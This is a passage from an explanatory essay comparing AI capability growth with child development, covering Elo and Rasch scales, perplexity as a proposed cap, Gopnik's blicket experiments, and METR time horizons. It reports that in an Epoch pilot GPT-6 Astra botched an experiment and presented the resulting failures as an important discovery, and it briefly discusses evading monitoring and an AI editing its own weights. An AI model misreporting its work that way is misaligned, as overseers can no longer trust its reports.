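For a player 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and P is 1/1.1, or 91%, which is odds of ten to one. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so 400 Elo points equal 2.303 logits, and one logit is about 174 points.

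The US Chess Federation estimates a new player's initial rating from their age. It assumes about 50 points per year of age, so an eight-year-old starts at 400, up to 1,300 for adults. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has had. Enthusiasts who run tournaments between chess programs rate the strongest programs at around 3,600.

Go programs provide a rarer kind of evidence because they kept improving after they had passed the best humans. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at 3,739, and a later program, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the older version. It also won 89 of 100 against a stronger version of AlphaGo rated 4,858, close to the 87 wins that the gap in ratings predicts.

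| Gap | Elo points | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Average two-year-old to average 25-year-old, on tests | – | 8 to 11 |
| Eight-year-old chess newcomer to adult newcomer | 900 | 5.2 |
| Adult newcomer to Carlsen at his peak | 1,582 | 9.1 |
| Carlsen at his peak to the strongest chess programs | about 720 | 4.1 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero | 1,446 | 8.3 |
| Best professional to ASI, by the rough conversion above | – | 6 to 9.5 |

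The gap between Carlsen and the best chess programs is one of the smallest in the table. It is less than half the gap between an adult newcomer and Carlsen, and smaller than the gap between an eight-year-old newcomer and an adult one. Yet Carlsen has no realistic hope of winning a match against such a program. A gap of only about 4 logits is enough for complete dominance in a contest, so an AI wouldn't need to improve nearly as much as a child does in growing up before it could beat us at something that matters.

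### Why the numbers don't line up

The rows of the table all use the same unit, but they do not share a scale. Elo ratings compare players with each other, while the Rasch model compares people with test items. A chess game is much longer than a test item, so a slightly better player has dozens of moves over which a small advantage can add up. Suppose one player wins 60% of games and there are no draws, which is a lead of 0.4 logits. If the two play matches of 101 games instead, the same player wins about 98% of the matches, a lead of almost 4 logits, even though neither player has improved. A logit in chess may therefore stand for a smaller difference in thinking than a logit on a vocabulary test.

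Chess ratings and W scores also have different, arbitrary zero points, so a rating of 2,000 can't be compared with a W score of 520.

Ratings also summarise results against the usual opponents. The Financial Times reported that in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a trick that another program had found. Based on ratings alone, he would be expected to win almost none of them.

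A more basic problem is that a scale calibrated on people can't measure ability beyond the best human's. Test publishers estimate an item's difficulty from how many people pass it. If nobody passes, the Rasch model can't give the item a finite difficulty, just as it can't give a finite score to a newborn who fails every item.

One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten imagined a "speed quotient" on which the average runner scores 100 and each standard deviation is worth 15 points. Usain Bolt would score about 195. With the commenter's average of 5 metres per second and standard deviation of 1, a car doing 40 metres per second would score 625. That score is meaningful because speed can be measured in metres per second without comparing runners. Intelligence has no such unit, so nobody could tell from an "IQ of 625" what its owner could do.

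Researchers can avoid part of the problem by calibrating on AI systems. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or tests for AI, into a single scale. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. This method places systems and tests on the same scale and works even when systems have taken only some of the tests. However, a 20-point gain on the index can't be converted into years of childhood. Recent scores run from about 120 upwards and look like IQs, but the unit isn't defined by a population of people, as an IQ point is.

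### Preschoolers, students and experts

A few years ago, people in the industry often described AI progress in terms of levels of schooling. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compared the language model GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate.

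The two men's estimates for the same two models differ by several years of school. Each relied on his impression of the models in conversation or on exams, without a common test. School years are also unequal steps, like years of mental age, and there is no school grade above the doctorate.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects from history to law, allows a partial check. Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 10% for GPT-2 and 82% for GPT-4, a gain of 3.7 logits. The average person gains 4.6 logits on the W scale between the ages of five and eighteen.

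The two numbers measure different things, though they are close enough to make Aschenbrenner's comparison look reasonable. A real preschooler can't read MMLU and would score 25% by guessing, hardly worse than GPT-2. The exam mostly rewards knowledge, and a language model absorbs far more of it than any pupil. An average over easy and hard questions also tends to understate a gain in logits. GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph about unicorns but couldn't have followed a story the way a five-year-old does.

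Understanding AI describes how such tests stop distinguishing between strong models. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU in 2025, but about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so nobody can honestly score much above 93%. A model that knew everything would therefore score only slightly higher than GPT-4.1. School levels and school exams both end at about the same point, just below superhuman ability.

### Problems no human had solved

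Unsolved problems in mathematics can test AI beyond the best human level, because people can often check an answer they couldn't find. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at a rival company. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

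Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. The result demonstrates superhuman mathematics, but we can't tell from the finished proof how much of the achievement came from the number of agents, their speed, or better ideas, which correspond to the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom distinguishes.

Solving an open problem also doesn't show how far an AI is above humans. The solution is beyond what people had managed so far, but perhaps only just beyond it. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that a certain logic problem, called 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Human experts had failed to find the answer for decades. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs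 within days. That they understood and improved on the result so quickly supports Millidge's point that checking is easier than finding, at least for results this close to what people already know.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting the size of the jump. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not suggest where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

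They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". It comes from the text-prediction stage of a language model's training. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

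Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures for log-perplexity, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't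 know what they will be.

A few percentage points separate a 2023 chatbot from a system that solves problems no human could, so anyone who had seen only the percentages would have called the gain small. TheZvi (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even small language models did it better than people. By that standard, AI became superhuman before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI could still use perplexity to rank models, but it would need other evidence to work out how far a model with a given perplexity exceeds people.

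Ranking models from different companies isn't easy either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) explain that OpenAI measured its 13 models on text from its own codebase. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts words into more tokens, which makes each token easier to guess and Anthropic's numbers lower.

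Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that the measure misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

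| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points at almost the same loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

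Kaplan's other two complaints are about incentives. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no drawback. Companies under such a limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce aims that developers didn't intend. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

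Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast). If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov doubts, even a strict cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The proposal's critics and defenders thus agree more than they seem to, since both accept that perplexity tracks part of the gain and that nobody has a measure of all of it.

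### Does more intelligence keep paying off?

A gain in ability matters less if extra ability stops being useful beyond some point. Some games certainly have such a limit. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides in draughts ends in a draw. Even a superintelligence could not beat their program from the opening position.

Prediction has softer limits. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends the forecast by about a week, and another tenfold improvement adds only one more week. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to do only slightly better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because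 people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that cells grow at their own pace, some data do not exist, and laws and habits slow progress, so a country full of geniuses would spend much of its time waiting. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In some runs of the AI Futures Project's model, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. In others, good research ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, so the acceleration dies out.

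Mathematical results from 2026 provide evidence for both sides of this dispute. Until October, people who believed in firm limits could cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since no amount of intelligence helps with a problem that is exponentially hard for every method. That supposed limit turned out to be a gap in human knowledge. A month later, OpenAI released a proof of a real limit. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n^2.25 steps, and no future mind will find a fundamentally faster method. Doubling the size of the grids therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8.

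Limits of this kind apply to one task at a time, so they do little to constrain an agent that can choose among tasks. A careful eight-year-old can hold anyone to a draw at noughts and crosses, so growing up adds nothing there, but it helps a great deal with renting a flat or running a hospital. Similarly, an AI at the limit of weather forecasting could be far from the limit in designing machines or negotiating contracts. In a contest, an AI also needs only to be better than its opponent. Chess programs may be close to the best possible play, but Carlsen still can't match them, because people reached their own limit about 4 logits lower.

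## Is growing up the same kind of change?

A gap in logits measures how much an ability has grown but doesn't show what changed. An adult might have much the same mind as a five-year-old, with more speed, memory and vocabulary. Or the adult might understand the world through ideas that a five-year-old doesn't have. The answer affects the critics' objection about changes of kind, because if childhood also contains such changes, people's values have already survived some of them.

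The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children pass through four stages and see the world differently in each. In his best-known test, an adult lays out two equal rows of coins and then spreads one out. Young children say the longer row now has more coins. At around seven, they realise that moving coins about doesn't change how many there are. Piaget believed that they could now undo an action in their heads, and that this helped them with many other problems. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, report that researchers could never agree on the ages at which the abilities appear, and that even many of Piaget's followers gave up the word "stage". His idea that complex abilities rest on simpler ones has lasted better.

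The psychologist Susan Carey made a different case for changes of kind in her 1985 book *Conceptual Change in Childhood*. She told four-year-olds about an organ they had never heard of. Those who learned that people have it tended to assume that dogs do too, but those who learned that dogs have it seldom assumed that people do. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by how much they resemble people, and that by about age ten they have replaced this idea with a biological one, in which people are one kind of animal among many. Gopnik and Wellman describe such changes as children revising intuitive theories, which they test against evidence somewhat as scientists do.

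The rival account is that children gain only capacity, not new ideas. A child who can keep one thing in mind compares the lengths of the rows, while a child who can keep two in mind also notices the gaps between the coins. Capacity does grow. *The developmental trajectories of executive function from adolescence to old age*, a study of people aged 10 to 86, found that working memory and planning keep improving into early adulthood and can start to decline in the twenties. The smooth curves on the W scale are not evidence for this account, because the average would rise gradually even if every child made a sudden leap at a slightly different age.

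Both accounts are probably partly right, and the part Carey gets right supports the developmental analogy. A four-year-old who loves the family dog as a sort of furry person learns by age ten that it isn't one, but usually still loves it. Carey didn't measure affection, so this is an everyday observation rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that a value can survive a change in the concepts behind it.

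### What children lose

Growing up also makes people worse at some things. Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, showed people a box that lights up when the right blocks are on it, and told them that "blicketness" makes it light up. Adults tend to assume that each block either works by itself or doesn't work at all. One group first watched a demonstration in which the box needed two blocks at once, and then saw the box tested with new blocks. Block D did nothing by itself, but the box lit up when D and F were on it together. This could mean that F lit the box alone and D is not a blicket, or that the box needs two blickets and D is one of them.

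| Age | Called block D a blicket |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6 to 7 | 56% |
| 9 to 11 | 60% |
| 12 to 14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

The four-year-olds were not just saying yes to everything. When the demonstration suggested that single blocks started the box, only 13% of participants of all ages called D a blicket, and 15% did with no demonstration. The four-year-olds were also not just using the word more loosely. When asked to start the box themselves, 84% of those who had seen the two-block demonstration used more than one block, compared with 53% of the six- and seven-year-olds.

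The four-year-olds led the adults by 3.5 logits, whereas the average adult leads the average four-year-old by nearly 6 logits on the general Woodcock-Johnson composite. The 3.5 is a rough estimate because the groups were small (about 30 children in each of the three new age groups saw each demonstration), but there is little doubt that the four-year-olds did better. Gopnik's group found the same pattern among poor families in Peru.

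A second experiment replaced the blocks with dolls that either played on or avoided two risky toys. Western adults tend to attribute people's actions to their personalities, even when the evidence points to the situation. Twelve- to fourteen-year-olds shared this habit when they had no evidence, but when the evidence pointed to the toys, they gave it up more readily than six-year-olds or adults did. Gopnik and colleagues conclude that experience alone can't explain why people become less flexible, because the teenagers had plenty of it.

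Adults also stop exploring too early. Liquin and Gopnik used blocks that earned either a reward or a penalty, depending on two features. For instance, black striped blocks might earn a penalty and black spotted ones a reward. After one bad result, adults often avoided all black blocks, so they never learned that the spotted ones were good. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks, including the bad ones, and learned the rule.

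*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) compares growing up to simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts "hot", jumping between very different solutions, and then "cools" until it makes only small improvements to a good one. Children can search this way because adults feed them. Gopnik grants that adults do better on almost all laboratory tasks, and that children, though good at thinking of new uses for a tool, are poor at making a new tool that works.

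Later work has narrowed the claim. The adults in the blicket experiment only watched, and *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports that adults do substantially better when they can choose which blocks to test. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* reports that older children explored more broadly than younger ones in its experiments. Adults may therefore lose less of their ability than of their readiness to doubt the obvious answer unprompted.

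Early language models seem to have had the same habit as adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI agents reliably worked out one-block rules but failed on two-block rules, perhaps because they had learned from text that adults wrote. Newer models explore far better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, Greg Kamradt of the foundation behind the test reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

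The trade may weaken the persistence version of the argument. If people's values settle partly because people become less flexible, some of the constancy between ages ten and fifty does not show that values can withstand a gain in ability. An AI that kept exploring as it grew more capable would not have this loss of flexibility to help keep its values stable. Nobody seems to have tested whether someone who readily drops an assumption about blocks also readily drops a value, so this remains a conjecture.

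### Where the gain comes from

A child's brain develops on an inherited timetable. It forms many more connections between nerve cells than it will keep, then strengthens some and prunes the rest, and puberty brings another round of changes. According to Gopnik, more than 60% of the calories that a four-year-old uses at rest go to the brain, compared with about 20% in an adult. By about age seven, chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat, but even in foraging societies children can't support themselves until at least fifteen. Until then, other people support them and teach them a great deal.

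Learning from people can also make children less inventive. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* describes a puzzle box with several solutions. Children aged seven to eleven who had watched somebody open it found fewer new solutions themselves.

AI development follows no set timetable. Developers add computing power, data, reinforcement learning or a better design in whatever order they choose and whatever amounts they can afford. The result is often a different system. A 25-year-old has the same brain they had at five, though much changed, whereas a company may train a new model from scratch and sell it under the old one's name. The old model's values don't carry over unless the company trains them in again. So growing up is more like a single system that keeps learning, late in its training or after its release, than like a series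 of products.

### The punished child

Byrnes thinks children are born with drives towards kindness, but this leaves open how those drives operate when a parent intervenes. In a published chat, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discuss a child who is punished for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Alexander says that most children learn at least some of the first lesson, and that a few people would follow it even if they had absolute power. He asks why an AI whose trainers punish it for stealing shouldn't do the same.

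Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold contains no instructions for making fur. Those come from the animal, and a species without them would just be cold. Growing fur in response to cold takes more inborn machinery than growing it regardless of the temperature. In his view, punishment likewise selects from a "parts list" that human children already have. He cites the Soviet attempt to raise a new kind of person, which he says produced ordinary people because the new kind wasn't on the list.

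Alexander offers a much simpler explanation. Five-year-olds are bad at stealing and get caught even when they expect to get away with it, so "never steal" works better for them than "steal when nobody is looking". By the time they could steal competently, the rule has become a habit that they never test again.

Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen with an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, but thinks that people have too many instincts about cheating for it to explain honesty. His evidence is a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do badly when the rule concerns letters and numbers, and much better when it concerns catching a cheat. Psychologists disagree about whether instinct explains the difference. Even if it does, being good at spotting cheats is very different from being honest, and the Soviet Union was not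 a controlled experiment. Alexander's explanation therefore holds up better against these objections than he seems to think.

It wouldn't be much comfort about AI, though. A habit that lasts because nobody retests it is like the adults' avoidance of black blocks. Under RL a system keeps trying alternatives, so if its training continued after it had become a good thief, it could learn that theft is rewarded. The habit would be safer if developers instilled it early, as Aydin and colleagues propose, and later training never rewarded an exception, but nobody can guarantee the second condition.

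Alexander then asks whether an engineer could build a network with the brain's structure, give it a child's experiences and get a child's morals. Yudkowsky says no: "That dataset ain't even formatted right for gradient descent." Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. In people, evolution produced the rules for learning over millions of generations, and children then use those rules to learn. Alexander concludes that in AI one procedure does both jobs at once. This counts against the third premise of the developmental analogy, that AI training resembles within-lifetime learning. The objection is weaker for the kind of AI Byrnes expects, whose programmers would write the drives into the code and use training only for the learning.

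Yudkowsky also estimates how much a child inherits. The human genome has 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or 750 megabytes in total. If 90% of it does nothing, and a tenth of the rest affects how the brain wires itself, 7.5 megabytes remain. That is tiny compared with what an adult brain contains, so nearly everything in an adult's head must come from experience. But 7.5 megabytes would hold about 150,000 lines of computer code at fifty characters a line, and Byrnes guessed that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines. That leaves plenty of room for inborn kindness, though not for an inborn opinion about shoplifting.

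### How much a child hears

Children also learn from far less language than AI systems do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, by the estimate used in BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is roughly 110,000 times as much.

The comparison is unfair to the model, which covers more subjects than any thirteen-year-old knows, including tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese. It also leaves out what a child sees and touches. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the biggest language models get from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, such as views of the same kitchen, so it's hard to say how much it should count.

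Values may depend more on where the words a child or model learns from come from than on how many there are. A child hears most of these words from a few dozen people who know the child and will be around the next day, while a model's first stage of training uses text that isn't addressed to it, written by millions of strangers and including the words of con artists and villains in novels.

### Do models retrace childhood?

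If an AI gained its abilities in the same order as children, childhood would be some guide to which abilities come next. To test this, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, turned twelve classic experiments on children into text for LaMDA, an early Google language model. They changed the names and objects because LaMDA had been trained on the original papers and sometimes cited them. They ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 means as good as a child's.

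LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on understanding other people's beliefs, and 1.34 on cause and effect. It always preferred a character who helped to one who hindered. But it confidently picked out a bright blue wig when the researchers asked which objects were "zerpdas", their new word for blickets.

Those results fit the order version of the argument fairly well, since LaMDA could tell kind from unkind long before any language model could do much in the world. But LaMDA learned this from text, and knowing it needn't mean that LaMDA cared. It also offered to help people who had dropped things on purpose, a mistake that young children don't make.

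In other respects, models have developed in the opposite order from children. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, space, number and other people that children have before they can talk. They cite tests in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, came close to people at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven. The same model failed badly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which children can do at about three. Bigger models were no better at this. They contrast "scaling up" with "growing up", in which simple abilities come first and support the others. They don't think current designs rule out core knowledge, and they propose teaching it with large amounts of artificial training data.

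The starkest figures come from *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a vision test of 388 picture puzzles of the sort found in books for children under twelve, such as following a tangled line to its end or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, which is 2.8 logits lower. GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. On counting blocks, the adults got everything right and no model scored above 20.5%.

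Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children at one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The researchers think the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. Developers have replaced these January 2026 models several times since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can see now. But they do show that an AI system, unlike a child, can do well on university-level exams before it can reliably follow a line through a maze.

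The unevenness now appears in adult work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own researchers' and designers' jobs. Staff marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the models were better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about those models. A new employee might also allow too little room, but most would be embarrassed to have presented the resulting failures as a discovery.

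Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of general capability. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and to choose their own work over better work by people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says it falls well behind in important areas.

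People develop unevenly too. Vocabulary, for example, grows by four times as many logits as the ability to learn arbitrary pairs. But an adult who could settle famous open problems in mathematics would almost certainly notice a botched experiment. With AI, one ability is a much weaker guide to the others. There may never be a moment when an AI "comes of age", and it could become dangerous in one field while its judgement in another is still childish. The order version assumes that general judgement comes before general power, but an uneven system needn't develop in that order.

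### Going past the teachers

Almost everything a child learns is something an adult already knows, but a superhuman AI has to discover things that nobody could have taught it. Many critics consider this the deepest difference between the two. Byrnes explains it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* with the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than anyone knew when they went in, although they received no new information from outside.

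Byrnes breaks such open-ended learning into generation (producing many ideas), selection (keeping the ones that work), and accumulation (building further ideas on those, without limit). Evolution does all three with mutations, and science does them with theories. Pope had argued that AI won't take off suddenly as humanity did, because language models already pass on knowledge as richly as people do. Byrnes replies that this covers only generation.

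Byrnes spends most of his effort on selection. Sometimes events show that an idea is wrong, as when a bridge falls down. In formal mathematics, software can check a proof with complete reliability, so an AI can practise against it indefinitely. No such check exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business, so people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Discernment improves with use, even when nobody marks the answers. Byrnes grants some truth to the objection that people haven't got very far in those fields.

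The obvious reply is that people also learn this way. Byrnes himself says that the three parts apply to individual learning. A forty-year-old scientist knows things that none of their teachers knew, and learning them doesn't usually stop the scientist from loving their children. Even a preschooler figuring out how an unfamiliar box works forms ideas, tests them and keeps the good ones without help. So open-ended learning is an ordinary part of human life, and people's values seem to survive it.

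However, a person does far less open-ended learning than a superhuman AI would. Even a great physicist learns nearly everything from other people, and usually makes discoveries in only one field, where colleagues soon catch up. Human careers are therefore evidence that values survive a little open-ended learning, but they aren't evidence about a mind that has worked out most of what it knows for itself.

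In 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models did not have all three parts to any significant degree. A model could detect a mistake while it worked, but couldn't then correct its permanent knowledge as a person would. Its conclusions stayed in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, unless developers trained on them. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself.

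In mathematics, the results of 2026 have met most of his conditions. The agents clearly generated ideas. Proof-checking software did part of the selecting, but it can only check whether a step is valid, so the agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof must have used considerable judgment of their own to choose which unfinished approaches to pursue. Accumulation is the condition least clearly met. Agents can leave notes for each other during a run, and a company can train its next model on what they found, but this is still clumsier than a person changing their mind.

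AI's results are less consistent outside mathematics. The failures at Epoch were largely failures of selection, since a model that treats its own error as a discovery will build on the error. Byrnes never claimed that AI would stay like this, and the rapid change in mathematics suggests it may not.

### Copying and self-modification

A grown child is still one person, but an AI's owner can run many copies of it. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch's upper estimate, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Copies start with the same values as the original, including any flaw that testing missed. Siblings turn out differently, so an honest child may tell on a brother or sister, whereas copies of the same model are more likely to share a blind spot.

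Copies can also work in parallel on a single project, as the 10,000 agents did. A group like that resembles a company more than a person, and companies sometimes drift into behaviour that hardly any of their staff would have chosen. We can learn little from how children grow up about whether a group's aims stay the same as it gets larger and more capable.

People can change themselves only slowly and indirectly. Someone who wants to be less jealous can try therapy or avoid certain parties, but can't find the jealousy in their brain and turn it down. If Byrnes and Yudkowsky are right about inborn drives, this is a further reason why values persist, because the drives come from genes and nobody can remove them. An AI with access to its own weights, the numbers set during training, would have no such protection. It could edit a copy of itself, see how the copy behaved and try again the same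 day, judging each version by whatever it valued at the time.

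## How do the speeds compare, and does speed matter?

Growing up takes about two decades, and nobody has found a way to speed it up much. On the W scale, the average person gains 4.6 logits between the ages of five and eighteen, about a third of a logit a year. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Their exam scores differ by 3.7 logits, a gain of about 0.9 a year. Game programs have improved far faster. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after 40 days of training it was 8.3 logits stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

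School exams can't time the newest models, which get nearly everything right. Many researchers now use a measure based on working hours instead.

### How METR measures progress

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

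The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in programming, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It combines the successful attempts with a geometric mean, under which one hour and four hours average out at two. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as:

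P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model's chance of success is one half. Apart from b, this is the Rasch formula again, with the horizon as ability and human working time as difficulty.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success varies by task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project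 would be quicker.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings (log₂ 27). Over 20 months that is one doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the reported rate. Doubling every 3.6 months for the whole period would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours.

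The figures needn't agree, because the one hour and the 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. METR had already changed its tasks once, in January 2026, and warned then that it couldn't directly compare growth rates on the old and new sets over the whole period because it hadn't retested the oldest models (METR, 2026). On the original tasks, horizons had doubled about every seven months (196 days) between 2019 and 2025.

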